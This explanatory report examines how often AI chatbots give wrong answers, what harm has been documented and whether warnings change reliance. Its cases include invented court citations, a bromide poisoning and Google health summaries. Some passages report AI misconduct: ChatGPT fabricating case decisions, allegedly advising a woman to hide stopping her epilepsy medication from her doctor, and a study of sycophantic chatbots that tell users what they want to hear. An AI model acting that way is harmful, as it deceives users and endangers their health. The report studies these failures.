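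Three annotators with computing backgrounds found hallucinations in 163 of the 400 conversations (41%) and in 251 of the 800 answers (31%). Their definition was broad:

| Kind of hallucination | Answers | Share of all 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the facts | 157 | 20% |
| Conflicts with the user's request | 85 | 11% |
| Conflicts with itself or the conversation | 9 | 1% |

Only the first row consists of factual errors. In one example of the second kind, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. The annotators counted that as a hallucination, although the description could have been entirely true and many people would prefer that answer.

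The 251 wrong answers occurred in 163 conversations, so 88 conversations (22%) must have had two. If errors had occurred at random, only about 10% would have. A person who had received one wrong answer was therefore more likely than average to receive another, perhaps because some subjects are harder than others. Hallucinations appeared in 60% of answers to questions about mathematics and numbers.

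The conversations were real but not a random sample of use, because Ren and colleagues left out long conversations, very short questions, requests for stories or code, and any conversation from which the collection's owners had removed a name. The annotators also agreed only moderately on what counted as a hallucination. AuthenHallu is good evidence that errors were common in everyday use in 2023, but it only weakly supports conclusions about chatbots in 2026.

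### Why the results differ so much

Several of these studies changed one thing while keeping most of the others the same, which gives a rough idea of how much each choice matters:

| What changed | Comparison | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Easiest and hardest of the broadcasters' 30 questions | 9% and 48% |
| The standard | Significant inaccuracy, any significant issue, any issue at all | 20%, 45% and 81% |
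| Web search | Gemini 3 alone, and AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 | 28% and 9% |
| The age of the product | BBC answers in December 2024 and in mid-2025 | 51% and 37% |

The figures in the first row come from the same assistants and the same journalists, and exclude sourcing issues. The assistants rarely went wrong when asked how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but almost half of their answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues. The EBU and BBC could have published a much lower or much higher figure by picking different questions from their own list.

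The second row uses the same 2,709 answers each time, but the broadest standard gives a result four times as high as the narrowest. A strict rule can also lower the count. In NOHARM, an error counted as severe only if three physicians agreed, and one dissenting vote was enough to downgrade it.

The 28% in the third row is Google's own figure, a rare case of a developer reporting more errors than outsiders found. Google says that AI Overviews are more accurate than Gemini alone because they draw on search results. If the two tests used similar questions, search removed about two thirds of the errors. But the NewsGuard results show that search can also introduce errors when many web pages repeat a false claim. Search should help most with settled facts and least with disputed or recent ones, so tests of each kind will give different impressions of the same product.

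Newer products usually do better, but here time seems to have less effect than the question or the standard. The BBC comparison covers only six months, so it probably understates how much has changed since. Even so, anyone comparing error rates from a year apart should rule out differences in the questions and the standard before attributing a change to the model.

### ChatGPT's errors, counted twice

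The broadcasters found a significant issue in 36% of ChatGPT's answers. Two months later, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking had a major error. The first figure is more than seven times the second, but most of that gap does not reflect a real difference in error rates.

The first difference is the model. The broadcasters used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI's own figure for that model was 20.6%.

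Second, OpenAI's grader looked for false claims, whereas the 36% also includes poor sourcing, missing context and added opinions. Each assistant in the broadcasters' test had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of its answers.

| | Broadcasters | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 36% | 4.8% |
| Same model | 36% | 20.6% |
| Same model, accuracy only | 18–22% | 20.6% |

The figures now agree almost exactly, but neither confirms the other, because choosing another number from the same reports can't remove the remaining differences.

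The broadcasters asked only about news, while OpenAI used prompts that resembled everything people do with ChatGPT. An average over all subjects is almost no guide to the error rate in a subject that makes up a small part of it. If 5% of OpenAI's prompts were about news, for example, its overall rate of 20.6% would be consistent with major errors in none of the answers about news and 21.7% of the others, or in all of the answers about news and 16.4% of the others.

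The broadcasters also told ChatGPT to use a particular organisation's reporting, often in a language other than English, which few ordinary users do. This might have improved the answers by pointing ChatGPT to reliable pages, or worsened them by keeping it away from more recent ones.

The judges also differed. Journalists marked one set of answers, and a language model with web access marked the other. OpenAI believes that its grader catches errors people miss, which would make its figure higher than a human's for the same answers. But journalists know their own stories well and may notice errors the grader would miss, such as a misquoted minister. There is also no reason to think that what a journalist calls a "significant" issue is equivalent to what OpenAI's grader calls a "major" error.

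These differences may cancel out, or the true rates may be far apart. To find out, OpenAI could run its grader on the 678 ChatGPT answers the journalists have already marked. Any remaining gap would come only from the judges and their standards, since both would have marked the same answers.

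## What harm from wrong AI answers has been documented?

Courts have dealt with more than 2,000 cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, and a hospital has treated a man who poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over a death and several injuries that people blame on ChatGPT's advice. These examples don't show how many people wrong answers have hurt, because nearly all of them are cases that happened to come to light.

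The evidence varies a lot in strength. In a controlled experiment, researchers can compare people who used a chatbot with similar people who didn't. A collection of cases has no comparison group, but it can show that the same kind of harm keeps happening. A single confirmed case shows only that harm can happen, and a lawsuit starts as one side's account.

### A randomised experiment on medical advice

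The strongest evidence comes from an Oxford-led experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

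Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

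The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If the chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group did so about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

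GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when it had the full scenario, but only 66% of the time in conversation with participants. The participants then included a relevant condition in at most 35% of their final answers.

Part of the drop from 95% to 66% occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. In 9 of those 16, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms.

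The drop from 66% to 35% happened because people had to choose among the suggestions. Across the three models, a typical conversation included about two suggested conditions, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

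The models alone missed the relevant conditions about 5% of the time, but people using them missed the conditions about two thirds of the time. A developer that had tested only the models would not have found the higher rate, and simulated users didn't help to predict it. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for real people, and its scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to theirs.

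The experiment doesn't show that chatbots injured anyone, because nobody in it was ill. The chatbots also made no detectable difference to whether people decided to stay at home or call an ambulance, which matters more to a patient's safety than the name of the condition. But with 600 answers in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points in either direction, which would matter a great deal across millions of users.

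The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help real users. The doctors in the NOHARM study often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, so at least part of the problem remains with newer models.

### Invented cases in court

The largest collection of confirmed cases comes from the law. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about false AI-generated material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It normally includes a decision only if the court found, or at least implied, that someone relied on such material. The total was 2,334 in late November, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

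In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two American lawyers suing an airline over a client's injury cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers, though. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms.

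The costs to lawyers are the easiest to count. Vaquill found 158 American entries in which a lawyer had to pay a stated sum. The median was $3,000, 69 of the sums were $5,000 or more, and the largest was $110,204. The total was therefore at least $480,000, including penalties and payments towards the other side's legal fees.

Wrong AI answers also harm people who didn't use the AI. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a ruling in which New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented citations waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money. They can also damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on fake opinions.

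The losses of people without lawyers are harder to establish. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay legal costs. In an Australian appeal, the judges found that a man had cited fictitious cases, possibly with ChatGPT's help. They also found no merit in his grounds of appeal, so he would probably have lost anyway.

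Even this collection can't be used to count the harms from a particular product. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers include the name of a tool. ChatGPT appears most often, but the list also includes products made for lawyers.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin mostly credits better AI. That is plausible, but some of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, total 1,390, leaving 944 from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has since found more than 200 older cases, and the counts for recent quarters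 will probably rise too.

### Why so many of the cases are legal

Lawyers' mistakes come to light because the other side gains by finding them and can easily check whether a cited case exists. The judge may then describe the mistake in a public decision. This can make lawyers look unusually gullible, though they probably aren't. Charlotin told Robert that the database covers the United States particularly well because court information is more accessible there.

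When a parent gives a child the wrong dose, nobody is trying to prove the parent wrong, and no judge publishes an account of what happened.

Even in court, some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. Hicks (2026) warns in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opponent has no reason to point those out.

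Invented references can accumulate in large numbers in scientific papers when nobody has much reason to look for them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It conservatively estimates that AI invented 146,932 of the references added in 2025 alone. That is 0.13% of all the references audited, so the share for 2025 must be higher. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Each one probably does little harm, such as wasting a reader's afternoon.

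Charlotin doesn't think the number of court cases is large, "all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, supports that view. It compares more than 955 American entries in Charlotin's database with about 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, which gives a rate of about one in 41,000.

This shows that courts rarely have to deal with the problem, but it is weak evidence of how often AI misleads the people who use it. The 40 million cases include all those in which nobody used AI, while the 955 include only those in which someone was caught. If people used AI in 1% of the cases, the 955 would be 1 in 410 of those, not counting any invented citations that nobody noticed.

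### Counts based on news reports

The AI Incident Database covers every kind of harm from AI, and most of the 362 incidents it recorded in 2025, up 55% on the year before, probably had nothing to do with wrong answers. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes, including these:

| Theme | Incidents | Share |
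|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 19 | 13% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | 7% |

The 19 errors in formal records are the closest to factual errors, and at least nine of them involve court filings or rulings. The chatbot group mostly involves people who were planning violence or were suicidal or delusional. A few wrong answers appear under other themes, such as when Gemini and Grok misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard. Wrong information therefore probably accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of this batch.

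That share is no basis for estimating how common such harm is, because the mix of incidents depends on what Atherton searched for. Fifteen of the 148 incidents, about a tenth, come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed some reports about its election and then searched the local press for more. A search for poisonings would have produced quite a different set of incidents.

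Court cases give an idea of how much the AI Incident Database misses. In three months it added 19 errors in formal records, not all of them legal, while Charlotin was logging around 400 court cases a quarter. Those court cases have public rulings, so the database probably captures an even smaller share of the harm in people's homes. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes its work as always a fraction of what goes unreported.

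The OECD runs a similar monitor, but uses software to search news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, largely because the two collect reports differently. The AI Incident Database has human editors who review each submission, which Stanford HAI says produces better records but favours English-language news and prominent incidents.

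Both totals also depend on what journalists choose to cover, so they could fall even if chatbot mistakes became more common. Neither total comes with the number of answers people received, so a rise of 55% could mean that AI became more dangerous, that many more people used it, or that reporters paid more attention.

### A poisoning

The best-known medical case is a bromide poisoning that doctors reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2025. Illingworth (2026) retells it in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. A 60-year-old man had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, read there that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months.

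A man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He spent three weeks in hospital.

The link between the bromide and his illness is strong. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*, a report on another patient, lists psychiatric disturbances among bromide's known effects. Doctors often saw these effects in the early 20th century, when many medicines contained bromide.

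The link to ChatGPT is weaker because a laboratory can measure bromide but can't establish what the man asked ChatGPT or what he read three months earlier. The wording matters because bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as disinfecting a hot tub, so ChatGPT could have said something true about chemistry that was dangerous as dietary advice. The man had also studied nutrition and treated the diet as an experiment, so ChatGPT was not the only cause.

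In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question, and none of them repeated the mistake. Their answers were good apart from what they left out. Developers may have fixed this error, but four answers are too few to show how often it still occurs.

### Google's answers about liver tests

Unlike in the bromide case, the AI's exact words are certain for Google's AI Overviews, but whether they injured anyone is not. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports on an investigation of these summaries by the Guardian, a British newspaper. Some gave false information about liver function tests, which experts called "dangerous".

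According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), people who searched for the normal range got figures that did not account for age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with liver disease could compare their result with those figures, conclude that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

After the Guardian showed Google its findings, the company removed the summaries for certain searches about liver tests, but not for health searches in general. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* adds that slightly different wording could still bring up a summary. Google wouldn't comment on individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context.

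The investigation established what Google told people, but it did not show that anyone skipped treatment because of it. Google might be able to find out how many people saw the summaries before it removed them, which would at least show how many were at risk.

### A $31,150 bill

The clearest evidence of a financial loss comes from Canada. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer who cited invented cases must pay 31,150 Canadian dollars in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the province's legal regulator. An expert told the publication that this was the highest such sum in Canada. But the lawyer had a professional duty to check the citations, so the loss came from the failure to check as much as from the AI.

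A more recent American case shows that the harm can extend to clients. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on fictitious citations in three court filings. The judge ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs and barred him from representing his clients in the case, so clients who hadn't made the mistake lost the lawyer they had chosen.

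### Allegations against ChatGPT

The most serious recent claims are still allegations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy. גואטה (2026), in *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), reports that she was a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle. Her parents allege that she followed ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medication. They also allege that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

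In July 2026, a Florida pastor also sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT's advice kept him from getting treatment and nearly killed him (Reuters, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment*, 2026; CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). In a separate lawsuit, another man blames a mental health crisis on ChatGPT's advice about his treatment (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

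To prove the epilepsy claim, the parents would need to show what ChatGPT said, that their daughter stopped the medication because of it, and that stopping caused her death. These cases could eventually provide better evidence than the bromide poisoning did, because a court can order OpenAI to produce the conversations, and both sides will have experts examine the medical records.

Even if every allegation is true, the most harmful parts of the advice may not be factual errors. An instruction to hide something from a doctor is neither true nor false, so a grader that checks factual claims would not count it as an error, and a developer could reduce its error rate to zero without catching such advice.

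### Would people have been safer without AI?

A list of injuries leaves out the people AI has helped. Bean and colleagues note that many patients now describe a chatbot correctly identifying their condition, in one case after 17 doctors had failed to explain a child's pain. Those stories are no more representative than the lawsuits, but they do show that the harm from AI answers depends on what people would have done without AI.

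Suppose a million people have a medical question. If they all used a search engine, 60 would suffer a serious loss, while if they all used a chatbot, 50 would. These numbers are inventions, as is the overlap between the two groups:

| | Hurt if they search | Unhurt if they search |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt if they use a chatbot | 10 | 40 |
| Unhurt if they use a chatbot | 50 | 999,900 |

The chatbot spares 50 people from harm but harms 40 others who would otherwise have been fine, so 10 fewer people are harmed overall. A perfect record of harm after chatbot advice would list 50 people, including 10 who would have been harmed anyway. It would leave out the 50 people the chatbot spared, because they weren't harmed.

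Evidence of this kind is scarce and doesn't strongly favour either side. In the Oxford-led experiment, people using chatbots did no better than those using their normal sources, and were worse at identifying conditions. In the Penda Health study, AI reduced clinicians' errors without clearly improving patients' health. The results may differ because the clinicians could judge the AI's suggestions, while members of the public often couldn't.

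The right comparison also varies from person to person. Without a chatbot, the man with bromide poisoning would probably have gone on eating ordinary salt, which would have been far safer. The woman in Seattle already had a doctor and a prescription. But someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no other help, and an argument with one invented citation might still be better than anything they could have written alone.

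A favourable average wouldn't excuse a mistake that a developer could fix. In this example, if OpenAI could prevent half of the 40 new injuries without losing any of the benefits, it should. Comparing harms with benefits matters more to a regulator deciding whether to restrict medical answers altogether, since a ban would prevent those 40 injuries but also expose the 50 people the chatbot protects.

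### What an estimate of total harm would need

To estimate how much harm wrong medical answers cause across a whole population, researchers would need all the quantities in the earlier formula, plus the number of losses people would have suffered anyway. Some evidence exists for most of them, but none of it is good enough:

| What researchers need | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
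| Number of medical answers | Surveys in which one in six American adults ask chatbots about health at least monthly | Detailed usage figures from developers |
| Share with a major error | OpenAI's 2025 error rates for ChatGPT | A separate, current rate for medicine |
| Share that people act on | Bean and colleagues' participants, who used only some of the correct suggestions | How often real patients act on wrong ones |
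| Share that cause serious loss | Individual cases | The number of people who acted on similar advice unharmed |
| Losses without AI | Bean and colleagues' control group | What happens to real patients |

Multiplying four uncertain numbers, then subtracting an uncertain number of losses that would have happened anyway, would give a very uncertain answer. Researchers could instead start from the injuries, as epidemiologists do when they suspect that a food or medicine is making people ill. They would ask patients who had suffered a particular harm, such as an accidental overdose, whether they had consulted a chatbot about the medicine beforehand, and ask the same of similar people who took the same medicine safely.

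This could work with a fairly small study. If a quarter of the people who overdosed had consulted a chatbot, compared with a sixth of those who took the medicine safely, researchers would need about 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to rule out other explanations, such as that people who are more worried or more seriously ill may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to take too much medicine.

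Ideally, the researchers would also see the conversations, with the patients' permission, to check whether the chatbot gave the wrong dose or the patient misread the right one. They would have to ask every patient about chatbots, including those whose overdose seemed to have an obvious cause.

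## Does telling people that AI makes mistakes change how they use it?

Warnings can change how people use AI, but a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes has only a small effect. In some experiments it helped people catch errors, and in others it made no difference. An answer that begins "I'm not sure" has a more consistent effect, though it can discourage people from following good advice. Most of the experiments lasted minutes, while regular ChatGPT users may see the same notice every day for years.

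### What a warning should achieve

The aim of a warning is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Making people trust AI less isn't enough, because a parent who rejects a correct paracetamol dose may end up guessing.

Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and users accept 80% of both kinds. These numbers are inventions:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
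|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 8 |
| Warning that lowers trust in every answer | 36 | 4 |
| Warning that helps users spot errors | 72 | 4 |

Both warnings halve the number of wrong answers users act on. But with the first, users also lose 36 right answers, or nine for every wrong one they avoid. That is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as acting on a right answer does good. But if wrong answers are that harmful, users who can't tell them from right ones would do better to ignore ChatGPT altogether. A warning therefore has to help people recognise errors or persuade them to check answers.

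### General warnings

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues tested a warning modelled on ChatGPT's. They showed 419 American adults 18 questions each, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six of the answers were true, six contained a subtle falsehood and six an obvious one, such as a claim that something white was neon green. About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a note beside every answer saying that the answer might contain inaccurate information. All participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and rating a false answer 1 or 2 counted as detecting it.

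| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle errors detected | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious errors detected | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning made people more suspicious of false answers without reducing their confidence in true ones, which is the right pattern. But the effect was modest. Even with the warning, participants missed about two thirds of the subtle errors, and they were no less likely to "like" or share false answers. If people acted on wrong answers in proportion to how often they failed to detect them, this warning would reduce the number of people who suffered serious losses in the earlier invented example from 500 to between about 410 and 460.

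Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured whether people actually took an AI model's advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen advice that was often wrong. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. For another group, the researchers highlighted words the model had been unsure of, and for a third they removed the final answer so participants had to work it out from the reasoning.

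The results for the logic questions cover only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means people followed right and wrong advice equally often. The simple reminder produced the best ratio and was the only one of the three changes to improve it significantly. Highlighting worked more like the blanket warning in the example above, since people followed less of both the right and the wrong advice.

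The evidence that the reminder helps is weaker than it looks. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the bean jars. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, and only one was significant, with a p-value of 0.04, so it could easily be due to chance. The reminder also didn't significantly increase the number of logic questions that people got right.

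The largest recent experiment found less benefit. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A banner saying only that they were talking to an AI did not change their opinion of the chatbot. Banners that explained the sycophancy reduced trust slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had little effect on how much the advice influenced people. The result shows that people can trust a chatbot less and still be swayed by it, although the experiment tested sycophantic advice rather than factual errors.

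In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they examined. They cite a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another study they cite, by Spearing and colleagues, people became more sceptical of AI in general but were no less influenced by specific false claims.

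Asking people whether a warning affected them is not a reliable test. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer and some without, and rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. A banner at the top scored 3.26, but people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 on average. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more. With so few people, the study shows only that a warning can backfire, not how often it does.

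More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three tasks. OpenAI could, for example, warn parents that ChatGPT often gets children's doses wrong when it doesn't know the child's weight, if that were true. To write such a warning, OpenAI would need separate error rates for different kinds of question.

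### Telling people how accurate a system is

A published error rate gives more information than a general warning, and people respond to it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see each other again. Participants made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and told others nothing. Each figure was true of some model the team had built, but all participants saw the same predictions.

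People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read that it was 60% or 70% accurate, or had read no figure. Halfway through, after 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. The stated accuracy then mattered much less. It explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction before this feedback, and 1.4% afterwards.

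A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated figure no longer made a detectable difference after participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time, but it still did if the model had been right every time. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated figures, both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model.

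These results show that people can use a published error rate, but that a low one makes them follow wrong predictions as well as right ones. OpenAI's 4.8% error rate for gpt-5-thinking is an average over all subjects, so it could wrongly reassure a parent about a medicine dose.

The stated figure may also matter for longer in daily use than it did in the experiments. Yin and colleagues gave participants the model's score, but ChatGPT's users learn only about the mistakes they happen to notice, so ChatGPT will usually seem more accurate to them than it is. A published error rate higher than they expect could correct that impression.

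### Doubt in the answer itself

A chatbot can also add an expression of doubt to a particular answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of them wrong. For two of those groups, the researchers added an expression of doubt to the start of half the AI's answers, choosing at random among right and wrong answers alike.

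| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI with no expression of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." on half its answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." on half its answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |

(People in the first group never saw the AI's answers, so their 58.4% shows how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

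Adding "I'm not sure" to the AI's answers recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI, while the improvement from "It's not clear" was too small to be statistically significant. Expressing doubt helped even though its placement didn't indicate which answers were wrong, because half of the answers were wrong and any extra caution was likely to help.

That would not be true of a more accurate chatbot. Within the "I'm not sure" group, when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it expressed doubt and 43.6% if it didn't, a gain of 8.4 percentage points. When the AI was right, doubt reduced their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the overall effect of doubt is:

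8.4 × (1 − *a*) − 3.0 × *a*

The net change in correct answers is zero when the AI's accuracy, *a*, is about 74%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, randomly placed doubt would lead people to get about 2.4 fewer answers right in every 100. These estimates are imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis, but the same trade-off applies to any warning that appears on right and wrong answers alike.

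Compared with having no AI, seeing its plain answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. These effects balance if the AI is right about 75% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer about 8.5 more questions in every 100 correctly than without it.

When a chatbot is accurate, doubt helps only if it appears mainly on the wrong answers. Models have some of the information needed to tell which answers those are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that three older models assigned to their own answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. One of its measures, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly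 chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

The models scored 0.75 to 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the people only 0.59 to 0.60. So the models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but it didn't reach the reader. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them judge which answers were right.

The study involved 301 people, some of whom read answers that the researchers had reworded to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. But they didn't answer more questions correctly themselves, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. A parent who doubts an AI's answer about a medicine dose is in a stronger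 position, because the right dose is usually on the packet.

The way an AI words its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". A developer that chose these phrases carelessly could easily lead people to ignore good answers or accept bad ones.

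Even a careful developer couldn't make a model express doubt about only its wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.70 to 0.85 for telling right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. It estimates that a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold at least 38 right ones along with about 23 wrong ones. Expressing doubt about an answer is less wasteful than withholding it, because the user still sees it and can check it.

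### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing these warnings, medical disclaimers were disappearing from chatbots' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted how often the answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer was no substitute for medical advice.

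| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and answers about mental health account for more than half of it. In 2022, that model added a disclaimer to 81% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of its answers about medicines. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included no disclaimers.

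The team also tested models on images such as X-rays and skin photographs. It reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 1.05% figure doesn't match its results for individual models, which average about 10%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays.

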